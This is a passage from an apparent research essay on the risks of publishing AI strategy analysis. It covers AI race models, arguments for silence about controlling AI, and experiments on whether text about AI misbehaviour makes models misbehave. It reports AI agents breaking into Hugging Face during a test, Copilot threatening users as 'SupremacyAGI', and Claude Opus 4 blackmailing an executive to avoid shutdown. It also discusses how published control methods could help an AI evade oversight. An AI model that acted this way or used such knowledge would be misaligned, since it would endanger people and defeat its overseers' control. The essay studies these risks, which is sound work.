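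Altman replied the same day. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, he called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that OpenAI would "do the same". This is the most direct evidence for any of the texts, because a named reader agreed to adopt a specific proposal and gave the essay as his reason. But it covers only the first step and documents only a promise. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

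The company heads also had earlier reasons to agree. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI then paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks, and Altman wrote that the company had been discussing the pace of development for some weeks. Hassabis linked the essay to Google DeepMind's recent call for an industry standards body. A few days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were putting competition before safety. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that others had prepared the ground for Amodei. Amodei's essay may therefore have determined the timing and wording of OpenAI's pledge more than the company's willingness to make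 one.

Amodei's position as Anthropic's chief executive affected how people read his essay. Writing as the company's share sale approached, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. The technology investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives. A slower pace might help whichever company is ahead, so readers could accept all of Amodei's arguments and still distrust his proposal.

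Trump rejected the idea within two days. According to the chronology in *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he first said that slowing down would hand China an advantage. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, read the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Two governments that distrust each other can both treat a call for restraint as a trick that benefits the other. But Trump had long opposed such limits, so his refusal is weak evidence that the essay made an agreement less likely.

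On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and courts can't enforce it. It was signed seventeen days after Amodei's essay, and the external auditor resembles his first step. But none of the three measures sets a pace for development, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, the companies and the White House had plenty of reason to agree on some form of self-policing. It would be a mistake to credit the essay with the accord, or to conclude that the essay failed because the accord was weak.

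In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, outside evaluators did roughly what Amodei had proposed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, so they must have started by mid-September, within days of the essay's publication if not before it. Anthropic had presumably agreed to the visit while Amodei was still writing. The essay and the assessment therefore look like two results of the same decision, and whether OpenAI gives evaluators similar access would be a stronger test of the essay's influence. The speed-up METR measured can't show whether Anthropic took Amodei's advice, because nearly all of the period METR studied came before the essay.

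### Benefits are as hard to prove as harms

The evidence that these texts did good is no better than the evidence that they did harm. A reader of *Superintelligence* who went into safety research might have done so without it, a year later, after reading something else. If *AI 2027* made an official slightly more willing to negotiate with China, the benefit might appear only in a crisis, and the official might not remember where the idea came from.

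A single event reveals little about a text's influence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a text raises the chance of an agreement to slow AI from 10% to 12%, which many people would consider a great achievement for one piece of writing. If an agreement follows, there is only about a 1 in 6 chance that the text made the difference, because 10 of the 12 percentage points were there already. The same is true of a text that raises the chance of an attack on a data centre from 1% to 1.2%. Either effect could be important, but the history of a single text could not confirm it.

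The available evidence also overrepresents readers whose reactions became public. Vance happened to mention *AI 2027* in an interview, and the messages between OpenAI's founders became public because they later fell out and went to court. A military planner in Beijing or Washington who reads about MAIM will probably leave no public trace, yet the fear that a text will help an enemy is mostly about such readers. If a text privately encourages readers to cooperate, that effect is just as hard to observe.

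Some readers say in advance what would change their minds, which makes it easier to trace what influenced them, though officials rarely do this in public. In the discussion of Plan A, one sceptic promised to support some level of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or posed a security threat far beyond anything seen so far. If the sceptic supports an agreement before any of this happens, something else must have persuaded them, and others could ask them what it was.

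The five texts are also a poor guide to the effects of an ordinary strategy paper, because they are famous. Hundreds of others had few readers and no visible consequences. An author who used *Superintelligence* or *AI 2027* to predict the effects of a new paper would overestimate its potential benefits and harms, unless the author already had the attention of people like Altman or Vance.

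## Does telling rivals where they stand make an AI race more dangerous?

In a formal model of a technology race, a modeller can change what the rivals know about one another and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with historical cases. In the best-known models, telling rivals where they stand is most dangerous when they are close together, hostile, and in a race where a rival with even a small lead will almost certainly win. In other races, the same information can reduce the danger.

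### A race in which any lead wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

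A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, most teams differ in capability by far more than the one point a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake a rival that keeps full precautions by dropping its own.

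Armstrong and colleagues looked for the safety levels at which none of n teams could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this under three conditions, and safety can't exceed 1 in any of them.

- **Capabilities unknown.** No team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose s = μ/(en).
- **Capabilities privately known.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams take the most risk.
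- **Capabilities publicly known.** Everyone knows everything. The top team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

The formula for public knowledge follows from the second team's choice. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be roughly its AI's probability of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so a leader with a higher safety level than this would tempt the second team to overtake it.

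These formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| Race | Unknown | Privately known | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first race, each increase in knowledge makes a disaster more likely, which Armstrong and colleagues called an information hazard. In the second race, where enmity is lower and capability matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Total ignorance is the safest condition in all three races. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that condition in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. But total ignorance is hardly a policy option, because a company that tests its own models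 every week can't return to it.

### Close rivals and distant rivals

The averages combine two opposite effects of publication. For example, in a race between two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, suppose team A has a capability of 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75.

Suppose first that team B's capability is 1.4. B chooses a safety level of 0.7, A wins narrowly, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If someone publishes both capabilities before the teams choose, A learns that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

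Now suppose B's capability is 0.4. With private knowledge, A still wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is again 25%. Once both capabilities are public, A knows that B can't catch up even by dropping every precaution, so A takes full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Teams cut corners on safety when they learn they are close in the race, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. Whether publishing their positions makes the race more dangerous on average depends on which discovery is more likely and how strongly teams react to each.

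### Decisiveness

In the race above, a team with a lead of one thousandth of a point wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, considered this unrealistic, because research depends partly on luck and a weaker team may make the discovery first. They kept the other main features of the model but gave the first of two states this chance of winning:

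exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described. Some later work uses the same curve with different terms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, uses "technological uncertainty" for the inverse of decisiveness.

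The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see when two states know they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by about md/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by d/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 2/(me). The table illustrates this formula with e = 1.

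| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning for a state that alone cuts its safety level by 0.1 | Safety level both states choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |

Both states cut their precautions equally, so neither gains an advantage. Each still wins half the time, but with a more dangerous AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared public with private knowledge across all possible capabilities. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous when decisiveness is below about 6, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. When luck matters more, rivals who know they are level quickly restore their precautions, because cutting corners gains them less. States that don't know their rival's capability respond more slowly. Much of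 the danger under secrecy comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and these states win more often as luck becomes more important.

In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". This is true of their comparison with secrecy, but a race can be safer than it would be under secrecy and still be very dangerous. In their model, at a decisiveness of 6, evenly matched states with full enmity take only a third of full precautions. The threshold of 6 also comes from one set of assumptions, and nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

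They also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions, so the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know.

### How well the models fit real behaviour

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Americans learned that they were close behind and hurried to launch their own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Most countries that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons have not tried to catch up. In the race for long-range missiles, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force wrongly believed the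 Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly.

These cases illustrate the model better than they support it. Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast date from the same month and concern the same two countries, yet Sputnik counts as public knowledge of a small gap and the boast as private knowledge of a large one. The missile race also continued after the Americans had learned, by 1961, that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40. The model implies that a leader with such a margin should have relaxed, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

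In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a player's general attitude to risk made a significant difference.

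Further analysis of 338 participants suggested that players reacted to each other instead. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead. The second effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice, so it is fragile. That effect fits the idea that a state takes risks because it fears being behind. It fits less well with the idea that a state gives up once it knows how far behind it is, but the experiment is a poor test of this because each unsafe choice gained only half a step and a setback hurt nobody else.

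How a laggard reacts may depend on how hostile it is to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. An author who hopes to calm a race by showing that one side is far ahead should therefore consider how much the other side fears losing.

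### Openness about safety, goals and capabilities

The rivals in these models learn nothing about one another except their capabilities. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom compared several kinds of openness and reached a different conclusion about each.

He thought openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it did not give away too much else. Developers find out quickly whether their AI works but get much less feedback on whether it is safe. They can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety, and openness lets outside researchers correct their mistakes.

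He also generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and who controls it. Competitors that expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. The race models represent this as lower enmity. For two evenly matched states with a decisiveness of 4, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 moves them from half of full precautions to full precautions. But the stated goals have to be believable, and a rival may dismiss them as propaganda.

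Bostrom thought openness about capabilities would have mixed effects. It would help society prepare, researchers forecast failures of control, and governments see when they needed to step in. But he cited the model by Armstrong and colleagues as a reason to expect that openness would also make the race more dangerous.

Bostrom worried most about sharing scientific ideas and code in the last stage before very advanced AI, because developers with the same algorithms would be closer together. If making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished, a developer with a one-year lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead has to choose between the work and first place. Bostrom saw less danger in sharing ideas many years earlier, since they would spread anyway before the last stage. But a developer that plans to become secretive later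 can't use its present openness as a credible promise to share the benefits.

A strategy paper often contains several of these kinds of information. An essay on how two governments could verify a pause in AI training might describe inspection methods, which Bostrom would want widely known, and also estimate how far each government's AI development has progressed. Its author could publish the methods and leave out the estimate.

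### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. Two newer models let teams react, and they provide stronger support for disclosure.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms that keep advancing until they stop for good. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and follow. If they find out only after a very long delay, both may keep advancing until a disaster happens.

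Faster news does not always help, however. Each firm would prefer to stop second, and quick, reliable news reduces the loss from waiting for the other to stop first. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is probably rational but might be the kind that never stops. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can undermine an outcome in which both would have stopped at once, although very fast news restores it.

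In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can persist, and at high risk only restraint can. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

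The two pairs of models disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different information. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh focus mainly on whether a firm can tell that its rival is still advancing. An inspector could confirm that a company had paused its largest training run without reporting how good its models were.

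The second model also suggests that accurate strategic writing could make a race safer. If a paper persuaded both firms that the risk of disaster was high rather than low, it could move them from a situation where only racing is stable to one where only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh don't model this persuasion, because they assume both firms already know the risk. The persuasion would fail if only one firm believed the paper.

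### When a paper changes beliefs about decisiveness

Governments reading the invented memo on the nine-month lead would learn how much a lead is worth, rather than where they stand. That information concerns decisiveness, which both race models hold fixed.

Suppose that two level governments with full enmity believe that decisiveness is 2, so both take full precautions. After reading the memo, both believe it is 4. Under the formula for level states, each cuts its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 50%, although neither has learned anything about the other's capability. The chance rises just as much if the memo is wrong and decisiveness is still 2.

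The memo might raise enmity too. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "enmity" to mean everything that makes losing bad, including the size of the winner's advantage. A government that thought it could recover from second place has more to fear if the memo convinces it that it can't. A memo concluding that only a five-year lead would be decisive could have the opposite effect on both numbers and make the race safer.

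The model doesn't fit the memo perfectly. In the model, cutting corners raises the chance of winning most when the rivals are level, and a state with a long lead can relax. If the memo is right, both governments have most reason to hurry when the lead is just short of nine months, so the model's reassuring result that rivals compete less when they are far apart may not hold at that gap.

Publishing the memo may also have more effect than sending it privately to both governments, because each government would then know that the other has probably read it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out why this could matter: a state might cut corners if it believes that its rival thinks the race is decisive, even if the state itself disagrees.

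Governments can come to see a race as decisive without help from strategists. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was hard to say what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as better physics making the race seem more decisive.

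They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk needlessly. In 2023, they gave the example of excitement about language models at a time when, by their account, experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the example now mainly shows how hard it is to tell hype from a sound warning when it is published.

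### Company disclosures in 2026

Competitors can learn where they stand more directly from the companies' own measures of automated research and from METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. The leading American companies were close together early in 2026. If their race is highly decisive, the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that the worst time to publish their exact positions is when they are this close.

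Whether it is that decisive is unclear. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, because developers then know what extra effort will achieve. Much recent AI progress seems to be of this kind. But if the last step to transformative AI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, luck could matter a great deal, and openness would be safer than secrecy. Competitors also learn a lot about each other from released models, so a disclosure adds most when it covers unreleased ones, as METR's did.

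These race models leave out governments that regulate companies and citizens who vote. A competitor that learns from METR's estimate that it is falling behind may cut its safety testing, but the same estimate may lead a legislator to demand more testing. Bostrom counted such oversight among the benefits of openness about capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

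Anthropic removed sensitive details from METR's assessment. This roughly follows Bostrom's distinction between capabilities and scientific ideas, and it limits the harm if competitors would otherwise copy the methods. But readers can't tell whether the removed passages also contained evidence about safety, which Bostrom would want made public.

The delay before disclosure also matters. It was about four months for METR's review of Anthropic's July models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company could use such a delay to break an agreement and build a lead before anyone noticed. For companies that want to slow down together, early notice that a rival has begun a larger training run could be more useful than a detailed report on its abilities four months later.

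## What changes when AI systems read the analysis?

AI systems read strategy papers too, including papers about how to keep AI systems under control. Warnings about hazardous papers usually concern human readers, such as ministers, military planners and company heads. Bostrom's 2011 paper lists AI itself among the possible dangers, but the readers in its examples are people, firms and states. An AI system might use a paper against its authors' purposes or pick up bad behaviour from it, but it might also learn enough to do useful strategic research.

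### How public text reaches AI systems

Most public text reaches AI systems through training. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web and train a model to predict how each passage continues. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a model at this stage has no character but can imitate whoever wrote the text in front of it. One such model, given 143 words of an article it had not seen in training, correctly named the journalist Timothy B. Lee as the author. Later training teaches the model to play a single character, usually a friendly assistant.

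A chatbot can slip out of its assistant character. In February 2024 users found a prompt that made Microsoft's Copilot chatbot call itself SupremacyAGI, demand worship and threaten people who refused. Microsoft soon blocked the prompt. The model's training text presumably included many depictions of tyrannical AIs.

AI systems also get text through search. A system working on a task can look up web pages and read them as it would a document the user had pasted in. A model can therefore read a paper on the day it appears, even if the model's training ended months earlier. A model trained on a paper may retain little of it, whereas search supplies the exact wording and figures.

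Search also weakens the protection that obscurity gave. If only fifty people have read the memo on the nine-month lead, it may never reach a minister. But an AI assistant may find it as soon as one of the minister's staff asks what a lead in AI is worth.

### Two arguments for silence

In *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Stenseke defends two arguments that people who worry about the AGI control problem should not talk about it. The problem is how to control a superintelligent AI whose goals may conflict with human interests. He claims only "pro tanto" support for this policy, which means that the arguments count in its favour but other reasons could outweigh them.

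The argument from counter-productivity needs four premises:

1. People may one day build an AGI whose goals conflict with theirs.
2. That AGI would have reason to resist control.
3. It could read whatever people had published about controlling it.
4. Knowing about a control method in advance would make the method easier to defeat.

If all four are true, published work on control could help the very system that its authors hoped to restrain.

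The argument from suspicion is that openly discussing how to contain an AGI reveals an attitude that may make humanity look threatening to it. An AGI that sees humanity as a threat is more likely to act against people, so the discussion itself adds to the danger.

The two arguments apply to different AGIs and different texts. Counter-productivity matters only if the AGI already has goals that conflict with ours, while suspicion could turn an AGI against people it would otherwise have left alone. Leaving out technical details can address the worry about counter-productivity but not the one about suspicion, because a general call to contain AI could be enough to alarm the AGI.

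Stenseke considers objections to both arguments and finds them unsuccessful. One is that a superintelligence would think of every published method by itself. It may, but weaker systems might not, and people will have to control those first. Even a brilliant reasoner can't deduce which of several methods a company has chosen. Another objection comes from computer security, where designers try to build systems that stay secure when an attacker knows how they work. Publication lets other researchers find a method's flaws before a hostile system does. This is a good reason to publish methods that should survive exposure, but some useful methods may not be that robust.

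The argument from suspicion seems weaker. An AGI trained on human text would already have decades of science fiction and public debate as evidence that people fear AI, so one more paper would add little. A sudden silence might look more sinister than an open debate. The argument also assumes that an AGI would respond to a threat much as a frightened state does, but whether it would depends on its goals.

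Stenseke finds it inconclusive whether people should adopt the policy of silence. He thinks the arguments probably extend to alignment research, which is about giving AI the right goals in the first place, though perhaps less directly. He also recommends topics that people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt the policy. Researchers who stayed silent could hardly recruit colleagues or check one another's work. Silence would also protect only new ideas, because the old ones are already in the training data.

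Most strategy papers contain little that would help an AI system escape control. A plan for responding to an escaped system would be an exception. The memo on the nine-month lead is a less obvious exception. It implies that a company close to such a lead will be tempted to cut its safety tests, and a system with hidden goals could use this to work out when people are likely to be least careful.

### Does text about AI misbehaviour make models misbehave?

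Text could make a model dangerous even if the model never reasons about humanity's intentions. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people may learn to predict that an AI will deceive people, and then deceive people itself when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading models have. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. For one model, the team used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, which cut 9.3% of the main training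 data. For others, the team added AI-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would typically help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. Claude wrote the questions from AI safety texts, including *AI 2027*. In one question based on that scenario, a model designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals.

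The added documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The rest came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to other situations. The last column shows results on the matched questions after further training turned the models into assistants.

| What the models read about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Matched questions after assistant training |
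|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made these models worse, since removing it lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points. Adding good examples lowered it by 36 points, and most of that gain survived assistant training. The effect of the bad examples depended on when the models read them. Assistant training more than reversed the damage when the models read them throughout training, possibly because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to correct, but some of the damage remained when the bad examples came last.

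Even harmless further training can undo part of the correction. In a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining*, the team reported that such training moved models back towards their rates from before they were trained as assistants.

Tice and colleagues ran a simple test that measured choices between two written options. They trained each version of the model only once and left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use to teach models to reason. The good documents also closely resembled the test questions, although the textbook results suggest that the models learned something more general.

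In March 2026, for *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a team at OpenAI tried a version of the experiment on a larger model. It was about the size of the company's o4-mini and had already been trained on ordinary web text. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about good behaviour, trained another on the same amount about bad behaviour, and gave a third neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training.

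On questions like those in the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence, their scores did not differ significantly on average. On one test of difficult moral trade-offs, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on good ones. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of example might make misalignment more prominent to a model and so help later training.

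These results limit the earlier finding without refuting it. The team added documents to a model that had already been trained on a lot of text about AI, so they did not test what would happen without that text. They also thought that 340 million tokens might be too few.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has given the best-known example of text apparently shaping a widely used model. In a 2025 test, its Claude Opus 4 model controlled a fictional company's email and read in the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. In some versions of such tests, the model resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that the company announced in May 2026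 that it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company's technical post pointed to science fiction in particular.

The Next Web (2026) suggested that the test resembled the standard story of a cornered AI and that the model simply continued the story. The argument from suspicion would require the blackmail to be evidence that the model feared people, and on this reading it is not.

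Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the press accounts do not describe an experiment in which it retrained the model without the stories. When the company changed its later training, examples of safe behaviour helped only a little. Material that gave admirable reasons for acting safely worked better, as did conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Anthropic says the blackmail then disappeared completely. If so, developers can correct this behaviour whether or not stories caused it.

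*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reviews related evidence from an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversation but not always when they worked as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the link between cheating and being bad. This suggests that text can change what a model concludes about itself from its own behaviour.

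### How far the results apply to strategy papers

Strategy papers are mostly about what governments and companies should do. The documents in the experiments described an AI facing a choice and explained why it chose as it did, which few strategy papers do at any length. *AI 2027* comes closer, since its AI deceives the company that built it. The memo on the nine-month lead hardly mentions how AI systems behave, so the experiments provide little evidence about it.

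The amount of text also matters. A 20,000-word paper is about 27,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens to the main stage of training, equal to about 185,000 such papers, and 500 million at the end, equal to about 18,500. Leading models are trained on far more text than these small ones were, which would dilute a single paper further. It is still an open question whether a fixed number of documents could be enough to affect a model regardless of how much other text it is trained on.

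However, when the team also tried stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, these worked much less well than short, dense documents about how an AI behaves. The team suggests this may be because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, though the dense documents also matched the test questions more closely. Strategy papers are dense too, so a passage predicting how AI will behave might have more influence per word than a novel.

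These experiments all measured how models tend to behave. They hardly test the argument from counter-productivity, which is about the information models acquire. There is less doubt on that point, because models plainly learn facts from text. A strategist worried about an AI reader therefore has more reason to leave out details that would help it evade control than to avoid gloomy predictions. Developers can counter gloomy predictions themselves by adding good examples, which worked better in the original study than removing bad ones.

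### Public analysis as material for AI research

If AI systems eventually do most strategic research, as advocates of just-in-time strategy expect, they will learn partly from today's public analysis. Published writing may matter more for learning strategy than for learning mathematics, where a model can practise on millions of proofs that a program checks. In strategy, it has to rely more on written arguments and people's criticisms of them.

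Private analysis helps only the AI systems that have access to it. A system working for a small country's foreign ministry could not use the documents that circulated among AI governance researchers in 2019 unless someone shared them. If the best analysis stays private, outsiders' AI systems will learn from what is public, and could be confidently wrong as a result.

A poor paper can also mislead the AI systems that read it. If most public papers assume that a developer can make AGI safe by spending a reasonable amount, an AI system that does research and was trained on them may start from the same assumption and repeat it to everyone who asks. A published rebuttal would help, since the system could then read both sides. Work that openly corrects earlier mistakes is also better material for these systems than conclusions alone.

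An author who wants to help future AI systems do research has no urgent deadline. A paper that misses the training data for one model may reach the next, and search can supply it in the meantime. The paper has to exist before it is needed, but it doesn't have to appear years earlier unless human criticism would improve it. Because of search, delaying publication until after a system's training ends also doesn't prevent that system from misusing the paper once it can look it up.

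### Exclusion markers and data filtering

Authors can try to keep a text out of training data by adding a marker string, a long random code that no other text would contain by chance. Cooperating developers search their data for the code and discard every document that includes it. People who write tests for AI use these markers to stop models from learning the answers in advance. The method can fail even when a developer doesn't mean to ignore the marker. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, carries such a marker, yet OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of the collection had accidentally entered the training data.

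A code that marks a text to be kept from AI systems works less well for an argument than for a list of test questions. A journalist who summarises a strategy paper will leave the code out, and the summary may contain everything that made the paper hazardous. Translations and blog comments have the same effect. If many papers carry the same code, anyone who searches for it, including an AI system, gets a list of texts that were meant to be hidden from AI.

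Filtering by topic needs no cooperation from authors and can also catch summaries. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability only from 49% to 48%. But once the team had added documents about good behaviour, filtering did little to reduce misalignment. After assistant training, the models made misaligned choices 11% of the time with filtering and 12% without it. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out specific material, such as detailed discussion of how people monitor AI, because other researchers have found that thorough filtering can keep a model from learning much about a technical subject.

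Filtering training data by topic can also miss tendencies that spread through text that never mentions the topic. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) describes research in which AI models passed violent tendencies to one another through training data that contained no references to violence. If a developer trains a new model on text written by an older one, the new model may still pick up what the older one learned from discussions of AI misbehaviour, even if the developer removes every such discussion from that text.

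Neither method keeps a published paper from a system that can search the web. A model may learn nothing about a subject in training and then read the best paper on it during a task. Developers can block particular sites or switch off search when a system does sensitive work. They can't do this for a system they want to use for strategic research, because that research requires the strategic literature.

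Private circulation gives less protection than it used to. If an author sends an AI company a confidential paper on controlling AI, an employee may well ask an AI system to summarise it. To prevent this, the author would have to ask the company to keep the paper away from its models, which becomes harder as those models do more of the company's work. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads part of its research.

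## What are the reasons to wait before publishing?

The most obvious reason to wait is that a strategy paper can't be withdrawn once rivals have read it, while an author who holds it back can still publish it later. Another is that several people may have the same idea, in which case the least cautious of them decides whether it becomes public. Some people in the field even think that public strategy research tends to do harm regardless of its quality.

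### Keeping the choice open

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, credit him with triggering the British bomb project, although French results that April had already led other British scientists to alert their government. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but he couldn't take back what he had told his colleagues.

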